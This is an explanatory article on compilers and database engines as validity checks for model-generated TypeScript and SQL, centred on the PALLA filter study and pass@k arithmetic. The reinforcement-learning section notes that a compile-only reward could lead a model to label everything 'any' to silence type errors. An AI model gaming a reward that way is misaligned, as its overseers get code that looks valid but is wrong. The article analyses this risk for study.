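# Compilers and database engines as validity checks on language-model output, and what validity leaves unchecked

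## What a compiler or database engine can say about generated code

A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into a form that a computer can run. A database engine takes a query in a language such as SQL, finds the stored rows that match and returns them. Both reject text that breaks their rules, and they do so quickly. Much web software depends on the TypeScript compiler. Its July 2026 release builds the entire source code of the editor VS Code in 10.6 seconds, down from 125.7 seconds for the previous version, according to Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026).

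Language models now generate more code and queries than people can read, so automatic checks that take little compute are appealing. Researchers have used compilers and database engines to discard bad outputs, steer models during generation, train them and grade them. But a compiler receives only the program, not the request behind it, so it will accept a function that sorts a list backwards even if the request was to sort it forwards. How much these checks can improve correctness depends on the model, the language and the use, and researchers have had to measure it case by case.

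### How a model produces a program

A language model generates text in tokens, each a single character or a short string of them. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. The model takes the prompt and the prefix, which is the output generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the prefix. The loop repeats until the routine draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

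This loop does not check the output against the rules of TypeScript or SQL. The model has learned those rules from its training text, more or less well, and because each draw is random, it will sometimes break even a rule it nearly always follows. Plain sampling also never takes a token back. If the model calls a nonexistent function on the third line, the invalid call stays in the output, even though the model may write another forty lines. Two runs on the same prompt can produce different programs, only one of which compiles. Measurements in this field are therefore nearly all percentages of samples, where a sample is one complete output.

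### Two kinds of judgement

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program behaved properly on a test. Running a sorting function on a thousand lists is easy, but an oracle has to judge the results. The oracle may be a table of expected answers, a trusted older program, or a person. Testers also use a much weaker check, which is that the program must not crash. This check takes little effort because it needs no expected answers and works for any program, but for the same reasons it proves little. Compilers and database engines provide a similarly weak check.

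Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, give the formal version. They write an oracle as a function

O: Σ* → {true, false}

where Σ* stands for all the strings that a model can build from its tokens. A *validity oracle*, in the sense used from here on, is an external program that accepts or rejects an output without access to the task. An output is *valid* if the oracle accepts it. For TypeScript this means that the program compiles, and for SQL that the query runs without error.

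An output is *correct* if it does what the task requires, as judged by tests, a reference answer or a person. Correctness is therefore a relation C(t, s) between a task t and a string s, and no function of s alone can replace it. Suppose two tasks each call for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a number, one for the mean and the other for the median. A program that computes the mean properly is correct on the first task and wrong on the second. The validity oracle gives the program the same verdict both times, so the verdict must disagree with correctness on one of the tasks. A better compiler would not remove this disagreement, because the missing information is in the task.

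An output is *valid but wrong* if the oracle accepts it but it fails the task. If someone uses the oracle to test correctness, each such output is a false accept. A false reject is a correct output that the oracle refuses, which happens with TypeScript.

Most real oracles return more than a yes or no. Kim and colleagues model the output as a pair (v, e), where v is the verdict and e is the error that caused a rejection. In their experiments, they sorted failed TypeScript programs by the first error code the compiler printed, which roughly classified a model's mistakes without human labelling.

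### What the TypeScript compiler checks

TypeScript is JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, with notation added for types. A type describes what kind of value a variable holds and what a program may do with that value, such as divide a number or call a function. The compiler, tsc, reads the program without running it and reports each fault it finds with an error code.

Some faults are syntactic, such as a missing bracket or semicolon (TS1005). Others involve names, such as a reference to an undeclared variable (TS2304) or to a property that the object lacks (TS2339). The largest group involves types, and *The Basics*, the opening chapter of TypeScript's official handbook, describes several of these. A program may pass a string where a function requires a date (TS2345), call a string as if it were a function (TS2349), or compare two values that can never be equal (TS2367). In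 one of the handbook's examples, the programmer tries to simulate a coin flip with `Math.random < 0.5` but omits the parentheses that would call the function, so the compiler reports an error for comparing a function with a number (TS2365).

Generated code fails type checks far more often than it breaks syntax rules. In the TypeScript programs that Mündler and colleagues collected from open-weight models, 94% of compilation errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors.

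As the coin example suggests, a type checker can check some of a program's meaning. O'Reilly's *Getting to Know TypeScript* has a similar case, in which a loop over American states reads each one's `capitol` where the data has `capital`. Plain JavaScript runs this without an error and prints "undefined" three times. A type checker can catch the mistake because the spelling in the loop doesn't match the spelling in the data. A compiler catches only inconsistencies like this, either between parts of the text or between the text and the libraries it uses. It would not catch a program that spelled everything correctly but printed the capitals when the task called for populations, because that program would be consistent.

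A TypeScript program that compiles counts as valid even if it crashes on its first input. The O'Reilly chapter notes that the checker is meant to detect code that will crash but cannot always do so.

### What PostgreSQL checks

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database engine, processes a query in several stages, and the query can fail at most of them.

PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage* explains that the parser applies only fixed rules about the structure of SQL. It looks nothing up in the system catalogs, the internal tables that record which tables, columns and functions the database has, so it accepts `SELECT colour FROM unicorns` even if there is no `unicorns` table. The next step, the transformation process, works out which tables, functions and operators the query refers to and attaches data types to its columns. The engine rejects the query at this step if it names an unknown table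 or column. Fastware's *Beyond the prompt*, which describes the same step in PostgreSQL 18, says the engine also checks that the user has permission for the operation.

The remaining components, which Safari Books Online's *Query execution components* lists, prepare and run the query. The rewriter transforms it, for example by replacing a view (a stored query that users can treat as a table) with the tables underneath. The planner chooses how to fetch the rows, and the executor carries out the plan. The TypeScript compiler has no counterpart to the executor, which handles real data and can therefore encounter errors that no reading of the query would reveal.

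PostgreSQL gives every error a five-character code whose first two characters identify its class. Class 42 covers syntax errors, unknown names, type mismatches and missing permissions, all of which concern the query and the structure of the database. Class 22, "data exception", covers errors in handling values, such as division by zero. The table lists some of these codes with their nearest TypeScript equivalents.

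| Fault | TypeScript | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | TS1005 | 42601 |
| Unknown name | TS2304 (variable or function), TS2339 (property) | 42P01 (table), 42703 (column), 42883 (function) |
| Types that do not fit | TS2322 (assignment), TS2345 (argument) | 42804 |
| Division by zero | no error | 22012, if a row triggers it |

The difference in the last line comes from the languages as well as the checks. TypeScript keeps JavaScript's runtime behaviour, so dividing a number by zero gives `Infinity` and the program continues.

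### One TypeScript task and one SQL task

One small TypeScript task is to write a function that returns the mean of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. Here are three possible bodies for `function mean(xs: number[]): number`.

```ts
// invalid
return sum(xs) / len(xs);

// valid but wrong
return xs.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0) / xs.length;

// correct
return xs.length === 0 ? 0 : xs.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0) / xs.length;
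```

The invalid body uses Python's function names, a recurring error that Kim and colleagues report in models generating TypeScript. Neither `sum` nor `len` exists here, so the compiler reports TS2304. The next body adds up the list and divides by its length, which is correct unless the list is empty. For an empty list, it divides zero by zero and returns `NaN` ("not a number"). The compiler accepts this because `NaN` has the type `number`. The code would also pass a test suite that doesn't include an empty list, so code that is "correct as judged by tests" can still be wrong.

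Suppose a SQL table `drivers` has the columns `name`, `points` and `starts`, and the last two hold whole numbers. The task is to list the drivers who average more than ten points per start.

```sql
-- invalid
SELECT name FROM drivers WHERE score / starts > 10;

-- valid but wrong
SELECT name FROM drivers WHERE points / starts > 10;

-- correct
SELECT name FROM drivers WHERE starts > 0 AND points > 10 * starts;
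```

The engine rejects the invalid query with code 42703 because the table has no column `score`. The query below it runs without error but returns a slightly short list, even though it looks like a direct translation of the task. PostgreSQL drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another, so a driver with 21 points from 2 starts gets an average of 10 instead of 10.5 and is left out. On a database where no driver averages between 10 and 11, the list would be correct.

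### The same text under different settings

If we add to `drivers` a reserve who has never started a race, the query `points / starts > 10` divides by zero and fails with code 22012, although the same text was valid before. The oracle is a function from strings to verdicts only when everything else is fixed, so it is more exact to write O_c(s), where c is the setting in which the oracle runs.

For PostgreSQL, c includes the schema (the list of tables and columns), the user's permissions and, for run-time errors, the stored rows. It also includes resource limits, so a slow query can pass on one machine and fail on another. PostgreSQL has error codes for a cancelled query (57014) and a full disk (53100). The setting also includes how far the checking goes. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command returns the plan for a query without running it, so a researcher who uses it as the oracle will accept the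 division above whether or not the reserve is in the table.

For TypeScript, c depends mostly on compiler options and versions, and the defaults changed in 2026. Version 6.0, which Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 6.0* (2026) introduced in March, turned on the `strict` option by default, and 7.0 kept it on. The handbook still describes the old, lenient defaults, under which a variable without a stated type can fall back to `any`, a type that switches off most checks, and a program can use `null`, the empty value, anywhere. The harmless function `function half(x) { return x / 2; }` compiles under the old defaults but fails under the new ones because `x` has no stated type.

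The same change of version can also turn a rejection into an acceptance. The compiler used to target ES5, a JavaScript standard from 2009, by default, so it rejected the list method `includes`, which was added later. It now targets a recent standard by default and accepts the method. Microsoft also warns that, in rare cases, results can depend on how many checking processes run in parallel. A compile rate, the share of generated programs that the compiler accepts, is therefore hard to compare across studies unless each one states its compiler version and options, though this doesn't make the compiler a poor oracle.

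### When a correct answer has to be valid

A SQL query that ends in an error returns no result, so it cannot be correct on that database.

TypeScript is looser, because by default tsc reports type errors but still writes the JavaScript file. TypeScript's *noEmitOnError* documents the option that prevents this, which is off by default. The handbook's reasoning is that programmers will often know better than the checker, for instance when they are moving working JavaScript into TypeScript piece by piece. Many projects do not use tsc to produce their JavaScript. Flavio Copes' *Type-check without emitting files* describes how build tools such as Vite and esbuild strip out the types without checking them, which is much faster, while tsc runs separately only to check types.

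The types are removed before the program runs, so a wrong type may do no harm. For example, the correct `mean` function could store the length of the list in a variable declared as a string, `const n: string = xs.length`. The compiler reports TS2322, but once the types are removed, the JavaScript computes the right mean for every list. This is the false reject mentioned earlier, in which the oracle rejects a program that behaves correctly.

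Whether such a program counts as correct is up to whoever runs the evaluation. If the evaluation strips the types and runs the tests, the program passes. If it requires a clean compile first, as a team that runs tsc before every release would, the program fails, and validity becomes a necessary condition for correctness. Under that requirement every correct output is also valid, and the probability that a sample is correct splits into two factors:

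P(correct) = P(valid) × P(correct | valid)

The last term is the probability that a sample is correct given that it is valid. Suppose a model generates 1,000 programs, of which 400 compile and 100 pass the tests. Then P(valid) is 0.4, P(correct | valid) is 100/400 = 0.25, and their product, P(correct), is 0.10. Suppose some method then doubles the compile rate to 0.8. If the same fraction of valid programs is correct, P(correct) doubles to 0.20. If all 400 newly valid programs are wrong, P(correct | valid) drops to 100/800 = 0.125 and P(correct) stays at 0.10. A validity oracle measures P(valid) directly but gives no information about P(correct | valid).

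The identity also shows how much a model could gain from producing only valid code. Kim and colleagues found that TypeScript written by Google's Gemma3-12B compiled 95.0% of the time with no help. If the share of valid programs that are correct stays the same, removing every compile error would multiply correctness by 1/0.95, a gain of about 5%. SQL queries written by Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B ran only 25.2% of the time, so the same calculation gives a factor of almost four. That factor may be too high, because it assumes that repaired queries would be right as often as those that ran without repair, and a model that gets the column names wrong may well have misread the question too.

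### Four uses of the verdict

The simplest use of the oracle is as a filter. A program generates a sample and the oracle checks it. If the oracle rejects the sample, the program discards it and draws another. This is called rejection sampling. Because it wastes every token of a rejected sample, Kim and colleagues use past rejections to learn small functions that can abandon a sample partway through.

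Validity checks can also constrain generation itself. In constrained decoding, the sampling routine blocks any token that would make a valid completion impossible, then samples again from the remaining tokens. Mündler and colleagues point out that an ordinary compiler cannot do this check, because it expects finished programs and would reject nearly every unfinished one. They had to build a separate checker for partial programs.

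As a score, the verdict gives the compile rate, or for SQL the share of queries that run. Studies often print it beside a measure of correctness called pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples passes the tests. To estimate it for one task, a researcher draws n samples, with n at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The chance that a random choice of k from the n contains at least one passing sample is

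1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) here means the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten samples of which two pass, pass@1 comes to 0.20, pass@5 to about 0.78 and pass@10 to 1. The average over all tasks is the reported figure.

Compile rate and pass@k do not move together even when a method improves a model's samples, because compile rate is measured over samples and pass@k over tasks. If each sample has a 5% chance of passing, ten samples solve the task about 40% of the time, and if the chance rises to 10%, they solve it about 65% of the time. But when half of all samples already pass, ten samples almost always solve the task, so further improvement barely changes pass@10. A task that the model cannot solve at all stays unsolved however many of its samples compile.

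Finally, the verdict can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The same reward means more on a hard prompt than on an easy one, so GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares samples for the same prompt. It scores each sample by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

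Suppose a group for the `mean` task has eight samples: two correct, four valid but wrong, and two that do not compile. If correct samples earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Relative to that average, the two correct samples score +0.75 and the other six −0.25, so training favours the correct programs. If the reward depends only on whether a sample compiles, the average is 0.75. All six valid samples then score +0.25 and the two invalid ones −0.75, so training reinforces the four wrong programs as much as the two correct ones. Once all eight samples compile, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from the group, even if six of the eight are still wrong. A model may also reach that point more easily than by learning the language, since labelling everything `any` suppresses many of the type checker's errors.

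## Filters learned from the TypeScript compiler's verdicts

Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni built PALLA to stop samples that the TypeScript compiler would reject before the model finishes writing them. They had noticed that a model makes the same few TypeScript errors again and again. A short function can often recognise one of these errors in unfinished code.

A prefix filter is a function that reads the output so far and decides whether to abandon the sample. Using one doesn't require changing the model's weights or writing a grammar of the language.

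### How PALLA builds its filters

Kim and colleagues applied the same procedure to each model they studied:

1. The model writes programs for a set of learning tasks, with no filters in place.
2. The TypeScript compiler accepts or rejects each program.
3. PALLA groups the rejected programs by the first error code that the compiler printed.
4. For each group, PALLA sends failed programs and some valid ones to a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which writes candidate filters as small Python functions.
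5. PALLA tests every candidate on stored programs. A candidate has to catch failures from its group and leave valid programs alone. If it doesn't, GPT-5.4-mini receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of times, after which PALLA drops the candidate.
6. The model writes new programs with the surviving filters switched on, and PALLA repeats the process on the failures that remain. Each model went through three rounds.

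Grouping the failed programs by error code makes it easier for the larger model to write filters, because programs with the same error code often share a visible cause that a few lines of Python can detect. The larger model is used only during learning. Afterwards the filters run on an ordinary processor, and most of them do little more than search the text for a pattern.

A filter for Python function names in TypeScript, the error in the invalid `mean` function earlier, might look like this:

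```python
def calls_python_len(prefix: str) -> bool:
    return re.search(r"\blen\(", prefix) is not None
```

It returns `True` as soon as the prefix contains `len(`, and the sampler then abandons the program.

### Soundness, completeness and a looser standard

This `len` filter can wrongly reject a program that compiles, such as one that defines its own helper called `len` or mentions `len(xs)` in a comment. Kim and colleagues start from two strict properties to define how wrong a filter may be. Let φ(s) = false mean that the filter φ rejects the prefix s, and let s·s′ be the prefix followed by some continuation s′.

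- The filter is *sound* if, whenever φ(s) = false, O(s·s′) = false for every s′. It rejects only prefixes that no continuation can rescue.
- The filter is *complete* if φ(s) = false for every prefix s that no continuation can rescue. It misses nothing.

PALLA's filters only need to cover errors that the model makes, so they don't aim to be complete. They do aim to be sound, but that takes a lot of work. A sound `len` filter would have to track declarations, comments and strings, and a few more such requirements would make it a second compiler.

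Kim and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard. A filter is *distributionally sound* within ε if

Σ Pr(o) < ε

where the sum runs over all valid outputs o that the filter would have stopped at some point, and Pr(o) is the probability that this model produces o on a prompt from this domain. The `len` filter meets the standard for any model that hardly ever defines a helper with that name.

In the experiments ε was 1%, and PALLA estimated the error from the model's own learning samples. It also ran each candidate filter on 390 outside solutions to the benchmark, again with a limit of 1%, so a filter could wrongly reject at most three. The outside solutions were included because once some filters block a model's usual output, the model starts to write programs that were rare before, and a filter that looked harmless may block those.

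The 1% tolerance is defined as a share of all output, valid or not, so it is looser for a weak model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B produced TypeScript that compiled only 16% of the time, so 1% of its output could be about 6% of its valid output. The limit also applies to each filter separately. PALLA learned 132 filters for that model, and if each rejected a different 0.5% of the outside solutions, together they would reject 66% of them. The 1% limit alone would not have prevented a loss that large, though none seems to have occurred, because the model solved more tasks with the filters than without.

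The benchmark also has exactly 390 tasks, so the outside solutions probably include answers to the tasks on which Kim and colleagues later tested the filters. Those answers cannot leak into the model's output, but they could have removed filters that would have blocked a right answer in the test. Right answers to a new task would not have had that protection.

### Restarting without repeating a mistake

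When a filter rejects a program, the model starts again from the beginning. With plain rejection sampling, it could then immediately make the same mistake. PALLA avoids this by using CARS, a method that records dead ends, described in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025).

CARS stores rejected prefixes in a trie, a tree in which every branch is a token and every path from the root is a prefix. For each prefix u in the tree it keeps a number p_u, the probability that a continuation of u will avoid all the dead ends found so far. A dead end has p_u = 0, a prefix with no known dead ends beyond it has p_u = 1, and for the rest

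p_u = Σ P(a | u) · p_ua

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens a, and ua is the prefix u with a added. The sampler then draws the next token with probability P(a | u) · p_ua / p_u instead of P(a | u).

Parys and colleagues illustrate this with sums of zeros and ones, such as `1+0+1`. Suppose the model writes the invalid `0++`, and each of the three tokens had a probability of 0.45 when the sampler drew it. The number for `0++` becomes 0. For `0+` it falls to 0.55, for `0` to about 0.80 and for the empty prefix to about 0.91. The model can no longer write `0++`, so the probability that it starts with `0` falls from 0.45 to 0.39.

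Parys and colleagues prove that, with this last adjustment, the accepted samples follow the model's own distribution, restricted to outputs that satisfy the constraint. If one surviving program was twice as probable as another before filtering, it still is. So for any one task, the filters can raise the share of correct programs only by removing incorrect ones, and they cannot make a correct program more probable relative to an incorrect one that compiles.

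Full CARS also uses a fast checker to find every impossible next token at each position, and it records all of them, including those the model did not choose. In the example, this removes 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.64 of the probability after a single failure, compared with 0.09 for removing `0++` alone. In Kim and colleagues' pseudocode, PALLA records only the prefix that a filter caught, which makes it similar to adaptive rejection sampling, a weaker method that Parys and colleagues use as a baseline. Recording every impossible token would be impractical for PALLA, because it would have to run every filter on every token in the vocabulary, and a model like Llama has more than 128,000.

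### The experiment and its compile rates

The tasks came from the benchmark in *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), which uses small programs to translate two collections of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, into 18 other languages. These programs translate each function's name, arguments and types, the comment that describes the task and the unit tests, but not the body, which the model has to write. The model never sees the tests, and its code counts as correct if it passes all of them.

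For each model, Kim and colleagues used 100 TypeScript tasks with five samples each for learning and a separate 50 tasks with ten samples each for testing. They compared the filters only with unfiltered generation. They did not compare them with a grammar, the obvious alternative, because TypeScript has no official one and they judged that fitting an unofficial one to their task would take considerable work.

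| Model | Compiles without filters | Failures in 500 samples | Caught by the model's own filters | Caught by the top three filters | Extra tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16% | 420 | 99.3% | 75.2% | 914% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45% | 273 | 94.1% | 57.5% | 400% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 115 | 71.3% | 16.5% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 39 | 74.4% | 35.9% | about 80% |
| Gemma3-12B | 95% | 25 | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |

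Kim and colleagues report the first and last compile rates directly. The three in between are calculated from their capture rates, which are fractions of each model's failures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published capture rates of 71.3%, 82.6% and 61.7% correspond to 82, 95 and 71 of 115 failures.

With all three rounds of filters, Qwen2.5-1.5B's compile rate rose from 16% to 70%. Llama's also rose clearly, but the later rounds replaced one set of errors with another without raising the rate further. Gemma's compile rate did not improve.

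The table supports the idea that errors cluster, at least for the weaker models. Three of the 132 filters caught three quarters of Qwen2.5-1.5B's failures, while Qwen2.5-7B's errors were much more scattered. Errors are similarly concentrated in other languages. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 compile and runtime errors in C, C++, Java and Rust code generated by seven models. In C++, missing imports and mismatched types made up 77% of the compile errors.

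### Why new errors appear between rounds

Before any filtering, 260 of 500 programs from Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with TS1005, the code for missing punctuation. After one round, only 7 did, but failures with TS2304, the code for an undeclared name, had risen from 23 to 51. The increase gave GPT-5.4-mini more examples to work from, and in the second round it wrote an effective filter for undeclared names.

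The filters can produce this rise without teaching the model a new mistake. Each rejected program is replaced by a fresh draw, so everything that the filters let through becomes more common. If the 253 programs that disappeared from the TS1005 group had been replaced by the other kinds of program in their existing proportions, those other programs would have grown from 240 to 493, about twice as many. The undeclared names among them would have grown from 23 to 47, close to the 51 that Kim and colleagues counted. The same scaling would have raised the compile rate from 16% to only about 33%, which is why one round was not enough.

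The compile rate stopped at 70%, which is harder to explain. The filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B caught 99.3% of its unfiltered failures. Removing only those failures would have left 80 valid programs and three failures, a compile rate of 96%. Part of the explanation may be that Kim and colleagues measured the capture rate on samples the filters had been learned from. They describe Gemma's 25 failures as the ones available for learning, and the capture rates are also consistent with a total of 25.

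The design of the test probably matters more. Every task had to yield ten outputs. Suppose that 32% of the model's programs compile on one task and none compile on another. On the second task, the model keeps generating programs until ten failures get past the filters, and those ten become the outputs. The compile rate averaged over both tasks could then be near 50%, even if the filters catch 99% of failures.

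The most active filter for Qwen2.5-14B, which rejects programs that assign a new value to a constant (TS2588), was triggered 645 times while the model produced 500 test outputs. Only 39 of 500 unfiltered programs had failed for any reason, so a few tasks must account for most of those rejections, unless the filter also rejected valid code. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in another part of their study, where models summarised workplace conversations without revealing private details. For Qwen2.5-7B, the worst task took 2,139 tokens per summary, about 15 times the model's usual number.

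### More compiling programs, but few more solved tasks

According to the appendix, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 13 of the 50 test tasks at pass@10 without filters and 29 with them, a gain of 16 tasks. The main text gives the figure without filters as 16, which is most likely the gain reported by mistake.

No other model gained more than two tasks. With 50 tasks and ten samples for each, a difference of one or two tasks could easily be luck, but the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B is too large for that.

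Much of this difference between the models comes from using pass@10, which barely rises on tasks that a model already solves often and stays at zero on those it never solves. If 50% of a model's programs for a task compile and 20% are correct, ten samples include at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A perfect filter removes all the programs that don't compile and no others, which doubles the share of correct programs to 40%. This raises pass@10 to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99%, a gain of only ten points.

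The gains come on tasks that the model already solves, but rarely. Raising the compile rate from 16% to 70% multiplies it by 4.4. If the share of correct samples rises by the same factor, a task solved by 2% of samples would be solved by nearly 9%, and its pass@10 would rise from 18% to 60%. A small model that fails mostly on punctuation may well have many such tasks. Qwen2.5-14B's programs already compile 92% of the time, so its share of correct programs can rise by a factor of at most 1.08.

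This arithmetic assumes that the compiler rarely rejects correct programs. TypeScript can reject them, as it did with the wrongly labelled `const n: string`, but this seems to be rare on these tasks. When Cassano and colleagues ran TypeScript programs from OpenAI's Codex model without checking their types first, the share that passed the tests did not change significantly. Most of the programs with type errors were also wrong when run.

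That finding also suggests that a program that narrowly fails to compile is unlikely to be correct apart from the compile error. The feedback experiment of Nogueira and colleagues gives more direct evidence. When a program failed, the model saw the error and could try up to two more times. In 54% to 84% of cases, depending on the kind of compile error, the error disappeared but the program still failed its tests. Only 5% to 15% of the programs ended up correct. The rate was lowest, at 5.3%, for undeclared variables, which would raise TS2304 in TypeScript. The figures don't carry over directly, because these were contest problems in other languages and repairing a program is different from sampling a new one. But they show that programs with compile errors often have wrong solutions too.

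Kim and colleagues use pass@10 for another purpose, to check that the filters had not pushed the models towards trivial functions that compile but do nothing useful. Pass@10 would have shown a collapse on that scale, but it might miss a milder decline. If the share of correct programs on a task fell from 50% to 30%, pass@10 would only fall from 99.9% to 97%. Pass@1, which is the share of correct programs, would fall by the full 20 percentage points.

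### The price in tokens

Filtering raised the number of tokens per sample from 46.1 to 467.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 167.7 to 838.8 for Llama. The increase for Qwen2.5-1.5B comes from its many mistakes, because the tokens written before each rejection count toward the total. Llama fails less often, but it tends to fail late. It finishes the function and then adds an explanation in plain English, which does not compile. A filter can detect this only after the model has generated almost the whole program.

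The record of dead ends also helps least with late errors. Parys and colleagues say the main weakness of CARS is that each rejection rules out only a tiny part of the invalid outputs if those outputs do not share an early prefix. For example, Llama can add its explanation to either of two versions of a function that differ in one variable name, and each version leads to a separate dead end.

For both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama, plain rejection sampling with the compiler uses fewer tokens per compiling program than sampling with the filters. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses about 288 tokens per compiling program with plain rejection (46.1 / 0.16) and about 667 with the filters (467.0 / 0.70). Llama uses roughly 370 with plain rejection and would use 839 with the filters even if every program compiled.

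The comparison puts the filters at a slight disadvantage, because most of the compiling programs from plain rejection would come from easy tasks, whereas the filtered model had to produce ten outputs on the hard ones too. But the gap is wide, and it affects how to interpret the rise from 13 to 29 solved tasks. Ten filtered samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B take as much compute as about a hundred unfiltered ones. On the task that 2% of unfiltered samples solve, ten filtered samples succeed 60% of the time and a hundred unfiltered samples 87%. Someone who can run the TypeScript compiler during generation would probably do better to use it directly.

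Filters make more sense where the oracle is slow or unavailable when the model runs. They also added much less overhead in the study's other domains. For MLIR, a language that compilers use internally, the overhead averaged 60.5%, and the compile rate of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 27.5% to 71.0%.

### A filter that is safe for one model only

One of the filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that begins with blank space. In essence it is a single line:

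```python
def starts_blank(prefix: str) -> bool:
    return prefix.strip() == ""
```

The sampler runs the filters after each new token. If the first token is a space or a line break, `strip` leaves an empty string and the filter fires. This makes no sense as a rule about TypeScript, because the compiler ignores blank space at the start of a function body.

The filter works as a rule about Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the learning samples, every output from that model that began with blank space was invalid, usually because the function body stayed empty. A function declared to return a number fails with TS2355 if it contains no `return` statement. The filter therefore rejected no valid samples, and it stopped the invalid ones it caught after one token.

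Google's Gemma3-12B often puts a line break before a perfectly good solution. On Gemma the same filter rejects most samples, valid ones included.

This distorts the score that Kim and colleagues use for transfer between models, which is the share of one model's failed samples caught by filters learned for another. Valid samples don't count, so a filter that rejected everything would score 100%. The filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B did score 100% on Gemma, but only because of the blank-space filter. Without it, the score falls to 56%, or 14 of Gemma's 25 failures.

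On average, a model's TypeScript filters caught 68.6% of its own failures and 65.3% of other models' failures, a ratio of 0.95. Kim and colleagues say that false alarms inflate this ratio. Gemma's filters also inflate it, because they caught 4% of Gemma's own failures but between 41% and 71% of other models' failures, which lowers the first average but not the second. Without Gemma's filters, the ratio drops to about 0.8.

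Even so, TypeScript filters transfer between models better than most. The ratio was 0.35 for MLIR and 0.24 for molecules written as text. Models that write TypeScript tend to share a few faults, such as missing punctuation, missing `return` statements and assignments of the wrong type, whereas in MLIR each model produces different nonexistent operators.

Studies of other languages also find that errors depend on the model. Nogueira and colleagues found that missing imports caused 93% of the compile errors in C++ programs written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1% of those in programs written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), on a language for business software, reports that models differ in both the number and the kinds of errors they make. Anyone who applies filters learned from one model to another should at least test them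 on the new model's valid output, which the transfer score does not cover.

A detector that uses a model's internal states instead of its text can also perform worse when the model changes. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) describes a classifier that uses these states to predict whether generated code is correct. On Code Llama, its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.77 after training on Code Llama's own states and 0.52 after training on other models' states.

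### Models that seldom fail

Gemma's 25 failures were too few to learn from. After PALLA divided them by error code, each group held only a handful, so GPT-5.4-mini had little chance of finding a pattern that would recur in new tasks. At its 5% failure rate, Gemma would have to write 8,400 programs to produce as many failures as Qwen2.5-1.5B did in 500. Kim and colleagues suggest larger learning sets or filters for narrower kinds of task, and acknowledge that either would cost more.

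Applying PALLA to Gemma would probably not be worth the effort, since so few of Gemma's failures come from code that doesn't compile. Larger models in general also rarely fail this way. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends a benchmark of contest problems to many languages, finds that wrong answers are the most common failure for almost every model and language. Empty programs and trivial syntax errors occur mostly in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and almost never in those with 30 billion or more. PALLA is therefore most useful for small models, or for languages that a model has rarely seen.

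Some errors are hard to filter out however many examples there are. Suppose a model keeps writing `xs.len` where it should write `xs.length`. A filter that rejects any prefix containing `xs.len` would also reject every correct use of `xs.length`, because the wrong name is the beginning of the right one. A correct filter would have to wait for the next character to see whether the name had ended, and GPT-5.4-mini did not reliably write one. Kim and colleagues list errors like this among the limits of the method. The problem affected results most in their tests on PostgreSQL queries, where most models' gains were too small to be statistically significant.

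### The case for learning from validity alone

Kim and colleagues had unit tests for every task, so they could have labelled each program as correct or incorrect and learned filters from those labels. They chose not to, reasoning that the filters would then specialise in particular problems, when the aim was to help a model write valid TypeScript in general.

The form of the filters supports this argument. Like the compiler, a prefix filter receives only the text the model has written, not the task, so it cannot tell whether a program that computes the mean is the right answer. Given five failed attempts at the median, GPT-5.4-mini could, however, write a filter that recognises such attempts and rejects their shared mistake. That filter would rarely fire on 50 new tasks, and might well be wrong when it did. PALLA's validation would not detect this problem, because it checks whether a candidate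 filter rejects failed programs and accepts valid ones, but not whether the failures come from more than one task.

By the same reasoning, any property that depends on the text alone can serve as the label, not only validity. For molecules, Kim and colleagues learned filters from chemical validity and also from a score for how closely a molecule resembles a drug. The average score rose significantly for three of the five models.

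Some wrong programs may also have faults that do not depend on the task, such as reading past the end of a list. Nogueira and colleagues found that this fault caused between 28% and 60% of the runtime errors in each of their four languages. The TypeScript compiler usually accepts such code, so labels from the compiler count these programs as good examples. Labels from unit tests would at least include them among the failures to learn from. It is less clear whether a short function could spot the fault before the program is complete, since the check that makes a list access safe may be anywhere earlier in the code.

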